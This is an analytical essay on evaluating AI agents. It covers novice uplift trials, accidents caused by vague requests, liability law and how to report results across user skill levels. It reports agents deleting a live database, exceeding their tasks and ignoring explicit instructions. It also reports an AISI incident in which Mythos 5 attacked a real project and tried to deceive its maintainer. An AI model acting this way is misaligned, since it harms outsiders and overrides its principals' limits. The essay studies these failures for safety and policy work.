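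The limit set by physical skill can also rise. People improve with practice, and a model that can judge photographs or videos accurately could coach them. In the trial, 60% of the model group uploaded images for analysis, but uploading more images had no clear relation to success. That is evidence about how well the models of mid-2025 could coach, and the models in use in December 2026 are more than a year newer. So a company can reasonably use the trial to argue that physical skill slowed novices down that summer, but it can't assume the same limit will hold for its next model or apply the argument to work done entirely on a computer.

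### The case against relying on models' own scores

If trials with novices can't show that a model is safe, a company might ignore them and go by what the model can do alone. Companies have taken precautions on roughly this basis. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds, which is a much weaker finding than showing that it did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes a similar decision by OpenAI, which as a precaution treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached the High level in biology.

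The objection to basing a threshold for novices on the model's own score is that the score can greatly overstate what novices will achieve with the model. In the Oxford medical trial, people using the models named a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in biology, even though their participants had hours to work and several models to compare. Physical work adds a further loss that no written test measures. If a large share of the model's capability is lost at each stage, such a threshold will be triggered too early.

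When a risk threshold trips too early, protections against misuse can hinder researchers with legitimate questions about biology. A company that repeatedly announces dangers that fail to appear may also find it harder to convince people of a real one. And a company that never checks its models' test scores against what people can do with those models won't learn whether passing a test indicates real risk.

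These objections show that a model's score is a poor predictor of an average novice's success, but they do less to show that a company should wait for novices to succeed before adding protections. Companies are deciding on protections before release, and users, methods and software will keep improving afterward. If a model alone can't do the intellectual part of the work, even with the best available elicitation, a novice is unlikely to manage it with the model's help, so a company has some basis for ruling out the risk. If the model can do it, a trial with people is useful for estimating the current risk and finding which step holds people back, but it isn't enough to conclude that the risk is absent. The early precautions by Anthropic and OpenAI therefore look defensible even in light of the laboratory trial, whose main result could not rule out that models more than doubled novices' chances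 of success.

### The cautious choice of principal

When a user deliberately misuses a model, harm results if the user succeeds, so the cautious assumption is that the user is skilled and persistent. An evaluation that assumes a less capable user will make the model look safer than it is.

For accidents, the cautious assumption is instead that the user is careless. Accidental harm comes from the agent doing something its principal did not want, which is more likely when the principal gives vague instructions and skims the result. An expert evaluator who states every limit and reads every action is the best case for safety, so tests with such an evaluator will underestimate how often accidents happen.

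Testing a model with only one kind of user can underestimate the risk of either misuse or accidents. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task for 30% of expert users and 5% of careless ones, and causes a harmful accident in 1% of ordinary office jobs for experts and 6% for careless users. A company that tests only with experts will get a suitably pessimistic estimate of misuse, but its estimate of accidents will be too low by a factor of six for careless users. If it tests only with careless users, it will find the higher accident rate but miss most of the danger from misuse.

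OpenAI's framework partly allows for this by treating malicious users and misaligned models as separate sources of risk. It gives examples of what a company might show to rule out harm from a misaligned model, including that the model follows instructions consistently, "even when vague". Testing that claim requires vague instructions, which a skilled evaluator would not write unless asked to.

Skilled users, like careless ones, can make accidents likely. They may give an agent wider permissions and harder work, and may run several agents at once with little attention for each. The cautious choice when assessing accident risk is the combination of user and job that produces the most harm, and finding it may take several tests.

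Reducing one risk can increase the other. A model that works out what a vague request means, or asks for missing details, is safer with a careless user but also more useful to a novice who wants to do harm and doesn't know what to ask for. A company that improves how its model handles poor requests should therefore repeat its tests for misuse by novices, even if the model's biology knowledge hasn't improved.

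### When the principals are the company's own researchers

The frameworks also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The principals for these thresholds are the company's own staff, who are among the most practised users. OpenAI's High level requires an effect "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Google sets its automation level at a model that could do all the work of any of its AI research teams for roughly the same total cost.

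Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If more computing power and better algorithms together produced a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

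These thresholds depend on delegation to different degrees. A model that replaces a whole research staff leaves people to decide little beyond the goals, so their skill at day-to-day steering no longer matters. When researchers stay in charge and use a model to work faster, the speedup depends on what they hand over, how they describe it and how quickly they catch mistakes.

When Google assesses misuse risk, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its evaluators. For AI research, the principals are its own staff, and it doesn't expect any other group to put in much more effort than they do. It may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence of how close a model is to the threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) used this kind of evidence in October and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts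 of the work with people still involved.

A company can watch hundreds of people use a model for months on the work the threshold concerns, which gives better evidence than a short test by outsiders. METR, for example, had only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Observing this work also avoids the artificial goals of a recruited study.

But evidence from use arrives late. Google's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so the speedup comes before the classification. OpenAI tries to deal with this by giving its Critical level an early and a late indicator. The early indicator is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the late one is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The early indicator brings back the problem of elicitation, because someone has to get the agent's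 best work out of it before the staff have learned how.

Slow progress inside a company may also reflect either a model that isn't good enough or staff who aren't yet delegating well. A company average can't distinguish between the two. Staff can learn, copy a colleague's methods or build a better harness without any change to the model, so a model that was below the threshold at release could cross it months later. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by requiring a report on the company's risks every three to six months, separately from new releases.

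A company could look for early signs of such a change by comparing teams that do similar work with the same model. If one team has sped up far more than the others because of how it delegates, the rest can probably catch up. That team's speedup is then a better guide than the average to how close the existing model is to the threshold.

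## Vague instructions, harm and liability

In most of the experiments described so far, a misunderstood request counts as a failed task. When an agent has access to a company's live systems, a misunderstanding can also do damage. In 2026, an agent was reportedly working on a test version of PocketOS, a system used by car-rental businesses, when it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the deletion partly to an instruction that did not confine the agent to the test version. According to the law firm Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*, PocketOS recovered its data because its cloud provider had other backups that the agent hadn't reached.

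### Guessing what to delete

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to measure how often vague requests lead agents to do something the user did not intend. It contains 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Each family has one correct action and 32 versions of the request, which makes 2,208 requests in all. The versions differ in three ways:

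- How clearly the request states the intended action (four levels).
- How precisely it identifies the object, from a full, unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several candidates (four levels).
- Whether the action affects a contained test system or a shared live one (two levels).

The agents can run commands without asking for permission. After each run, a program compares the system with its state before the run. It checks whether the agent performed the intended action, whether it changed the wrong object, and whether it did more than the job required. Deleting a whole folder to remove one file would count as excessive, even if the file was the right one. A run is a safe success only if the agent performs the intended action without changing the wrong object or doing more than the job required.

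| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Wrong object | Excessive action | Either violation | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
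| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

Violations occurred in 27% to 46% of all runs. The paper's abstract reports a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

How precisely the request identified the object mattered most. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the request gave the object's full name, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references. The agents acted somewhat less often on vague references, but the share of all runs with a violation still rose from about 23% to 54%. Some of this increase is unavoidable because nobody can reliably pick the right object from a phrase that fits several, so the agent's mistake in those runs was to act without asking.

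Even when the user named the object in full, agents did more than necessary in 31% of the runs in which they acted. They also took little account of how much damage a mistake could do, acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared live ones.

Asking more questions did not always mean fewer violations. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but its violation rate was about the same in both. Its share of safe successes was 15.5% in the Codex harness and 25.3% in OpenCode.

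These rates do not predict how often accidents happen at work, because companies can require approval for risky commands and the models tested were not the strongest available by late 2026. But approval may protect users less than it seems to. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, although many of those approvals are presumably correct.

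### Damage that a better request would not prevent

Users report many agent failures that can't be blamed on a vague request. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents departing from what users expected, which they sorted into 23 categories. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the reports and departed from an agreed plan or expected course in another 11.5%. They took on work outside the task in 7.5% and took consequential steps without asking in 4.2%. Clearer limits might have prevented some failures in the last two categories, but the ignored instructions were already explicit.

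The percentages describe what people post about on Reddit. In the researchers' survey, the categories that experienced users had met most often were different from the most common ones on Reddit. Complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of reports over 18 months, so the mix of complaints may be changing as models improve.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows more directly that supplying context may not prevent harm. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access and a security exercise on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found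 no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI's instructions were partly to blame. It had misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly believed that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. However, agents did similar things in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

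Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then replayed the most serious case to test whether better information would have changed the outcome. The model resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With about four or more, however, it usually said when asked directly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

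A direct prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. An ordinary user would also put such a limit in the request rather than in a summary. Still, the stated limit prevented most attacks here, whereas none were prevented by giving the model the facts from which a person would have inferred that limit. For a user to be liable for an omission, it must have contributed to the harm, so failing to mention that the maintainer was real would not meet this condition if Mythos 5 would have attacked anyway.

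### Three parties and one deletion

Suppose an engineer works for a firm that runs appointment software for clinics. The engineer tells an agent to "clean up the old servers", and it deletes three servers that nobody has updated for a year. One still holds live appointments, and a clinic loses $100,000 as a result. The engineer is the user, the employer is the deploying firm, and another company developed the agent.

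The clinic can't sue the agent. In its overview *Agentic AI Part II*, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to refuse to treat agents as legal persons, since agents can't pay damages or appear in court, and to rely instead on agency law, product liability, contracts and statutes.

A claim could also rest on ordinary negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. In a version that compares one precaution with its effect, a party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

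B < ΔP × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the loss. If naming the servers took $20 of the engineer's time and cut the chance of a wrong deletion from 5% to 2%, it would save $3,000 in expected losses. The engineer should have done it.

The same test applies separately to the firm and the developer. The firm could have denied the agent access to live data, or kept backups it couldn't reach. The developer could have made the agent list the servers and wait for approval, or keep deleted data recoverable for a month. All three may have been careless. But the value of each precaution depends on the others. If deleted data stays recoverable, a vague request does much less damage, so naming every server prevents a smaller loss.

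An employer is generally liable to outsiders for an employee's negligence at work, so the clinic would probably sue the firm rather than the engineer. The clinic could also blame the firm for the firm's own decisions about access, training and backups. The firm's contracts with the clinic and the developer may limit what each party can recover.

### Whether agency law fits software

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. Section 7.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, makes a principal liable for harm to outsiders caused by negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent", a list that closely matches the acts of delegation. Section 213 of the previous *Restatement* was even closer to the server case because it expressly included giving "improper or ambiguous orders".

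It is less clear whether these rules apply to software. The commentary to the third *Restatement*, published in 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, which cannot be an agent in the legal sense. *AI Agents are not ready* reaches a similar conclusion about current AI, arguing that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent. The threat of a lawsuit also can't deter software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds more common ground between law and computer science, because people in both fields have worked on how an agent should act when its instructions are incomplete. But computer scientists have paid less attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with.

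Whether a court classifies the agent as a tool or as something like an employee may hardly matter when the engineer was careless. A court that treated the agent as a tool would still ask whether the engineer used a powerful tool with reasonable care, and an ambiguous order would count against them. The classification matters much more when the principal was careful. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even if it chose, trained and supervised that employee well. If courts treated AI agents like employees, the firm could have to pay for a wrong deletion even if the request was clear.

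A firm would also expect a human contractor given the same order to interpret it sensibly, and a contractor who deleted a live server without asking might owe the firm compensation. An AI agent can't pay, so the user, the firm, the developer or the victim has to bear the cost of its poor judgement.

California has limited one way of avoiding that cost. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's *Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In the server case, it applies to all three parties.

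The rule does not make any of them automatically liable, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could argue that the request was too vague, and the firm could argue that the agent should have asked for clarification. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude such evidence, but California Legislature's *AB 316* records that amendments in September 2025 clarified that it would not.

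A ban on blaming the AI is likely to deprive few defendants of a winning argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which that argument had succeeded. As an example of a failed attempt, it cites Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

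Even a clear instruction cannot give an agent permission that the user has no right to give. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into Amazon accounts. The account holders had told it to log in, but Amazon had not given permission. PYMNTS reports that the case is now before a federal appeals court. If one of the "old servers" had belonged to a clinic, an exact request to delete it would have been no better legally than a vague one.

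### When the agent is a defective product

Product liability focuses more on how the developer designed the agent than on what the user asked. In most American states, a product can be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Those risks can include ones from careless use, so a vague request does not automatically excuse the developer. If an agent permanently deleted a clinic's data after a vague request, the clinic could argue that a delay before permanent deletion would have been a reasonable alternative design.

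Such a claim would still be difficult. Courts disagree about when software counts as a product, a question that *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) discusses for AI agents. Product liability also often excludes purely financial losses, such as income lost because of missed appointments.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes the first difficulty by expressly including software. It applies, through national laws, to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introduction says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. It adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore could not rely only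 on a notice telling users to name every server.

But the directive would not help the clinic. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted a patient's private files, the patient could have a claim against the developer. The developer could not reduce what it owed the patient by showing that the engineer's request also contributed to the loss, though it might recover part of the money from the firm. If the injured person had made the vague request, a court could reduce the compensation or refuse it.

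The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. It requires developers of high-risk systems to supply clear instructions for use that cover the known risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. Organisations that deploy them must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, which makes the deployer responsible for providing a capable principal.

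These duties do not yet apply. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that tidies servers would usually fall outside the high-risk category, unless it were a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. Where the duties apply, breaking one could help an injured person show that a product was defective.

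### How a jury divided the fault for a Tesla crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court may divide fault between a careless user and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

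Tesla argued that the distracted driver, McGee, was entirely at fault. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility, according to CBT News. The other 67% went to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, almost twice the total compensatory damages, although the jury held McGee mainly responsible.

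The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In its brief, the Chamber opposes a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief asking the court to reverse the verdict.

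If a court split the blame for the deleted server in the same proportions, the result would depend heavily on who sued and under which rules. The table is based on the assumptions that the law covers the loss in each case and that the engineer's fault counts as the firm's.

| Who lost $100,000 | Rule | Developer pays | Firm pays or bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Each party pays for its own share of fault, as in Florida | $33,000 | $67,000 |
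| A patient with private files | EU directive | Up to $100,000, less anything it recovers from the firm | Whatever the developer recovers |
| The firm | Its own fault reduces its damages, as in California | $33,000 | $67,000 |
| The firm | It recovers nothing if mostly at fault, as in Florida | $0 | $100,000 |

The crash is an imperfect comparison. A driver must watch the road continuously, but people often buy agents so that they don't have to watch them. It is also easier to claim compensation for a bystander's physical injury than for lost data. But the jury could blame both the person who failed to supervise the system and the company that designed it.

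### Should the user or the maker pay?

The first argument for making the user pay is that the user has better information. The engineer's firm knows, or can find out, which servers its customers use. The developer doesn't know this and can't check every request. The second argument is that if developers had to pay for every misunderstanding, users would have less reason to specify their requests carefully. Developers might respond by raising prices or restricting what agents can do, which would also penalise people who delegate well. Carmakers' supporters have made related arguments in politics as well as in court. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, Electrek reports.

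One argument for making developers design for ordinary users who write vague requests is that a single product change can prevent the same mistake by thousands of people, many of whom will never read advice about writing requests. Users may also be unable to prevent the worst failures by watching more closely. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, users expected some severe failures, including bypassed security controls, to be hard to notice.

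Asking before a destructive action seems a minor inconvenience, since the same users rated unnecessary requests for permission at only 1.9 out of 5 for severity. But a developer could satisfy a duty to ask by showing so many prompts that users approve them automatically, and then blame the user for clicking "yes". A prompt gives the engineer a real chance to catch the mistake if it names the three servers and shows when each last received traffic, but not if it only asks whether to continue.

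It is better to assign each precaution to the party that can take it most reliably. Developers should make destructive actions reversible where possible and have agents identify what they are about to destroy. Deploying firms should control which systems an agent can reach. Users should supply facts that only they know and answer specific questions honestly. The developer would then carry much of the blame if the agent deleted the servers without first showing a list of them. If the agent showed the list and the engineer approved it without reading it, most of the blame would fall on the engineer and the firm.

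This division would not protect developers whose agents ignore clear limits, or excuse a firm that gave an experimental agent access to its only copy of customer records.

### What typical requests make foreseeable

Evidence about how people write requests can help a court decide what a developer should have expected. Most real coding requests in RealSWE stated only the problem or the feature, so a developer could hardly call such a request an unusual form of misuse. UnderSpecBench found that agents often act on vague requests in harmful ways. Its publication made it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to delete the wrong "old" object.

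Neither study measures how people word requests to delete live data. RealSWE covers bug fixes and new features, which developers can usually undo. People may be more careful before a deletion, and UnderSpecBench's designers chose how many of its requests would be vague. A court would need both the share of destructive requests that are vague and the rate of harm for each kind:

Overall rate of violations = v × rate for vague requests + (1 − v) × rate for precise requests

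Suppose agents committed violations in 54% of runs when the request referred to an object vaguely and 23% when it gave the full name, as in UnderSpecBench. If one request in ten were vague, violations would occur in about 26% of runs, and nearly four fifths of them would follow requests that named the object. If half were vague, violations would occur in about 39% of runs, and most would follow vague requests. Real rates should be much lower where companies restrict what agents can do. Still, a developer can't blame its users' vagueness for most of the harm without knowing how often their requests are vague.

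The same evidence can count against users and firms. Before July 2026, an evaluator could reasonably have thought it unnecessary to tell an agent not to attack strangers. AISI has since published what happened and is tightening its controls on internet access, so an evaluator who takes no precautions now has a weaker excuse. A firm that has read about PocketOS has reason to keep its backups where an agent can't access them.

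Developers have the best evidence on foreseeability, because their logs can show how customers phrase destructive requests and how often the agent misunderstands them. Companies rarely publish these figures, although certifying an agent as safe for ordinary users would depend on them. A lawsuit may force a company to reveal them. The jury in *Benavides* saw internal Tesla evidence, and the new EU directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person has presented a plausible claim.

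## Reporting results across a range of people

A developer who wants to call an agent safe for ordinary users has to test it with ordinary users. The developer also has to describe those users as carefully as the model and report separate results for people of different levels of competence, as well as the average.

### What a report would contain

Evaluators would state how many principals took part, how they were recruited and paid, what they knew about the work, and how much practice they had with agents. Evaluators would also describe what the principals could see and change, because someone who watches every command and must approve each deletion has a different job from someone who gets a summary the next morning.

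In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators running uplift studies in chemistry and biology to disclose participants' earlier experience with AI, any training the study gave them, and how the evaluators defined a "novice". Several people who had run such studies told them in interviews that participants' results depend heavily on their proficiency with AI. For example, some participants may not realise that they can upload pictures of an experiment to get help with it.

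The results would then show success and harm at each level of competence. Suppose an agent tidies servers for small firms. Its developer recruits 60 people who look after servers, 20 from each of three score bands on a short test of server knowledge, and each person gives the agent ten different jobs. A run counts as harmful if the agent makes a change or deletion the job did not call for.

| Test score | Share of customers | Mean success (95% interval) | Spread between people | Harmful runs | Harm the person noticed |
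|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 38% (30–46%) | 12 points | 8% | 5 of 16 runs |
| Middle | 30% | 55% (47–63%) | 11 points | 4% | 5 of 8 runs |
| High | 20% | 69% (62–76%) | 9 points | 5% | 8 of 10 runs |
| All customers | 100% | 49% (44–54%) | 17 points | 6% | About 45% |

The spread is the standard deviation of people's success rates after removing the effect of chance. The bottom row weights each group by its share of customers. A plain average of the 60 participants would give 54%, because the developer recruited as many high scorers as low scorers.

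If most of a firm's staff would score low, the table shows that the agent will fail more often than it succeeds for them, and that they will probably miss most of the damage. The firm could not learn either of these things from the 49% average. The difference between harm rates of 4% and 5% means little, since it is the difference between eight harmful runs and ten.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments with people, includes a template for stating results. A claim should include the population, task, type of AI access, comparison group and period, and specify where further evidence is needed. The invented trial had no group working without the agent, so the developer could report success rates but could not claim that the agent made anyone more productive.

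### Why the number of people matters

Suppose the true average success rate is 50% and people's own rates differ with a standard deviation of 15 points. If m people each run n tasks, the standard error of the average (its typical error as an estimate for the whole population) is

SE = √[σ²/m + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/(m × n)]

where μ is the average success rate and σ is the standard deviation between people. The first term comes from luck in who took part, and the second from luck in individual runs.

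| Design | Total runs | Standard error from runs alone | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 300 tasks | 300 | 2.8 points | 15.3 points |
| 30 people, ten tasks each | 300 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 300 people, one task each | 300 | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |

An evaluator who is the only person testing the agent and ignores the first term will report a 95% interval about 11 points wide. An interval for the population should run from roughly 20% to 80%. Running more tasks doesn't fix this, because the first term stays the same however many tasks one person does. The evaluator also can't estimate σ from their own results, because measuring variation between people requires at least two people.

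The formula assumes that the participants are a random sample of the population, although volunteers are often unusual. It also simplifies by assuming that everyone runs the same number of tasks, that one run doesn't affect the next, and that every run uses a different task from the same large pool.

The last assumption matters a lot. In the coding trial described in the first section, the task explained 32% of the variance in success. If tasks mattered that much here and all 30 people attempted the same ten, the standard error for a claim about tasks in general would rise from 3.9 to 9.6 points. Riedl and Weidmann faced this problem when they re-analysed the older experiment with one-way AI advice, which had found that people with AI outperformed the better of the person and the AI alone. When they treated its questions as a sample from a larger pool, the result held for two sets of classification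 questions but not for logic questions from a law-school entrance test.

The spread in people's scores is harder to estimate than the average. If each person did ten tasks, the raw scores would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, because luck adds to the real differences between people. Reporting that figure would exaggerate how much people differ. Even after removing the effect of luck, evaluators with a panel of 30 people could typically narrow the true spread only to between about 6 and 25 points.

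### Measuring competence before the trial

Evaluators can't sort people into skilled and unskilled by how well they did. Suppose 100 people each attempt ten tasks, with a 50% chance of success on every task. If the evaluators call the higher-scoring half "skilled", that half will average about 62% and the other half about 38%, even though all 100 people are equally skilled.

*CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark that compares people, AI and the two together on coding problems, reports that 12 of its 15 best performers relied on the AI strategically. Without a comparison with the other participants, this can't establish that strategic users do better, though it may be useful advice. Ratings based on transcripts, as in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, have a milder form of the same problem.

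Asking people to rate their own skill avoids the circularity but is unreliable. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 288 trainee and working schoolteachers in Taiwan, who rated themselves on 15 statements about AI and answered 25 multiple-choice questions covering the same four areas. The two measures correlated only weakly, with some teachers overestimating themselves and others underestimating.

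A written test of AI knowledge also has limits. One question asked which classroom task suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied. Someone could answer that correctly and still write a request that omits the one fact the agent needs.

A better approach is to measure each person's knowledge of the job with a short test, and their skill at delegating with a few practice tasks on a different agent, before the trial. Evaluators should report the two scores separately, because collaborative ability seems partly distinct from the ability to do the work alone.

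*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers choose their subgroups in advance, including by baseline skill and experience with AI, and calculate how many people they need to compare those groups. Such comparisons can require large panels. By the formula above, researchers who split a panel of 30 in half could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 20 points or more between the halves.

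### Four ways to cover a range

Evaluators can vary the written request, simulate the person, recruit people, or study people who already use the product.

| Design | Cost | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded versions of each request | Low: computing only | The effect of information missing from the request | Nobody steers or checks the work |
| Simulated users calibrated on people | Low to moderate, after collecting human data | How an agent responds over several exchanges | Probably understates differences between people |
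| Small human panel | High: recruitment, pay and weeks of work | Steering, checking and misunderstanding | Imprecise results for each group |
| Field data | Low for the developer, and often unavailable to others | Real goals, tasks and consequences | People choose their tasks, and the true outcome may be unknown |

Graded requests are a good place to start, because RealSWE already lets researchers choose which information each request contains. They can also weight the versions to match what real users write. An agent that fails with brief requests needs work before anyone pays to test it with a human panel.

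To calibrate simulated users, evaluators could have people attempt a sample of the tasks, adjust the simulations until their success rates match people's at each level of competence, and then check the match on held-out tasks. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, support using simulation for quick screening but not as a replacement for people. They warn that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, bias and the diversity of real users. These all contribute to the variation in people's results, so a simulation could match the average without matching the spread.

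One advantage of simulation over a table of group results is that it can be tailored to one person. In a study of SWE-WhatIf, which replays recorded sessions with new agents, Kim and colleagues had 16 developers rank three agents and then read simulated replays of their own sessions. Fourteen changed their rankings, and ten changed their first choice. The study doesn't show that the new choices were better, but a developer may find replays of their own sessions more useful than the average for a group they only partly resemble.

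Researchers disagree about what a small panel is for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies and argues that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold than usual, p < 0.005, for new claims about AI's effects. By the usual approximation, a trial needs about 70% more people to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold than to have the same chance of reaching p < 0.05.

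The number of people a study needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. Observing ten people closely could show that users approve deletions without reading the list, which is enough reason to redesign the screen, but ten people are too few to establish that 8% of runs cause harm.

Field data can cover more people than a panel, but people who choose one agent over another may differ in skill and in the work they bring. A developer can partly address this by randomly assigning users of a live product to different models. Someone still has to check whether the finished work was right, perhaps by having experts inspect a random sample that includes work users accepted without complaint.

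### Precedents in aviation and medicine

Aviation regulators already limit how much skill it may take to fly an aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.143 General* (2014) requires that pilots of large aircraft be able to move smoothly between flight conditions "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". This must hold under probable operating conditions, including the sudden failure of the most critical engine. A safe landing by the manufacturer's best test pilot is therefore not enough to meet the requirement.

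The same regulation sets numerical limits for strength. During these tests, moving the nose up or down may take no more than 75 pounds of force on the control wheel for a short time with both hands, or 10 pounds for a long time. It sets no such limits for skill or alertness. The rules for small aircraft in the Code of Federal Regulations come closer to defining a standard principal, because landing speeds and procedures must let "a pilot of average skill" land consistently within the published distance. Regulators still find the ban on requiring exceptional skill useful, since they repeated it in a rule for light-sport aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 22.105 Control and maneuverability* (2025).

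An equivalent rule for agents might be that users must not need exceptional skill at writing requests to avoid serious damage. Evaluators could quantify this, as regulators did for strength, by setting a maximum rate of harmful actions when a request is vague about what to act on. An important limit of the analogy is that pilots need a licence, so "average skill" means average among trained people, whereas anyone can open an account with an AI company.

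The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on testing how people use medical devices, known as human-factors testing, offers a model for testing distinct groups. It recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients who use the same pump would count as two groups. If a mistake affects one user in ten, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it at least once. A test of that size is good at finding common errors but gives only a rough estimate of how often each one happens.

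Reporting standards for medical AI also partly cover the user. Under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical studies of AI that supports medical decisions, researchers should describe the users and how they became familiar with the system. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the usual checklist for clinical trial reports, including items on the software's version and how people interacted with it. But the paper finds that existing standards give too little guidance on recording the instructions users received, how independently the AI acted, and how people changed or accepted its output.

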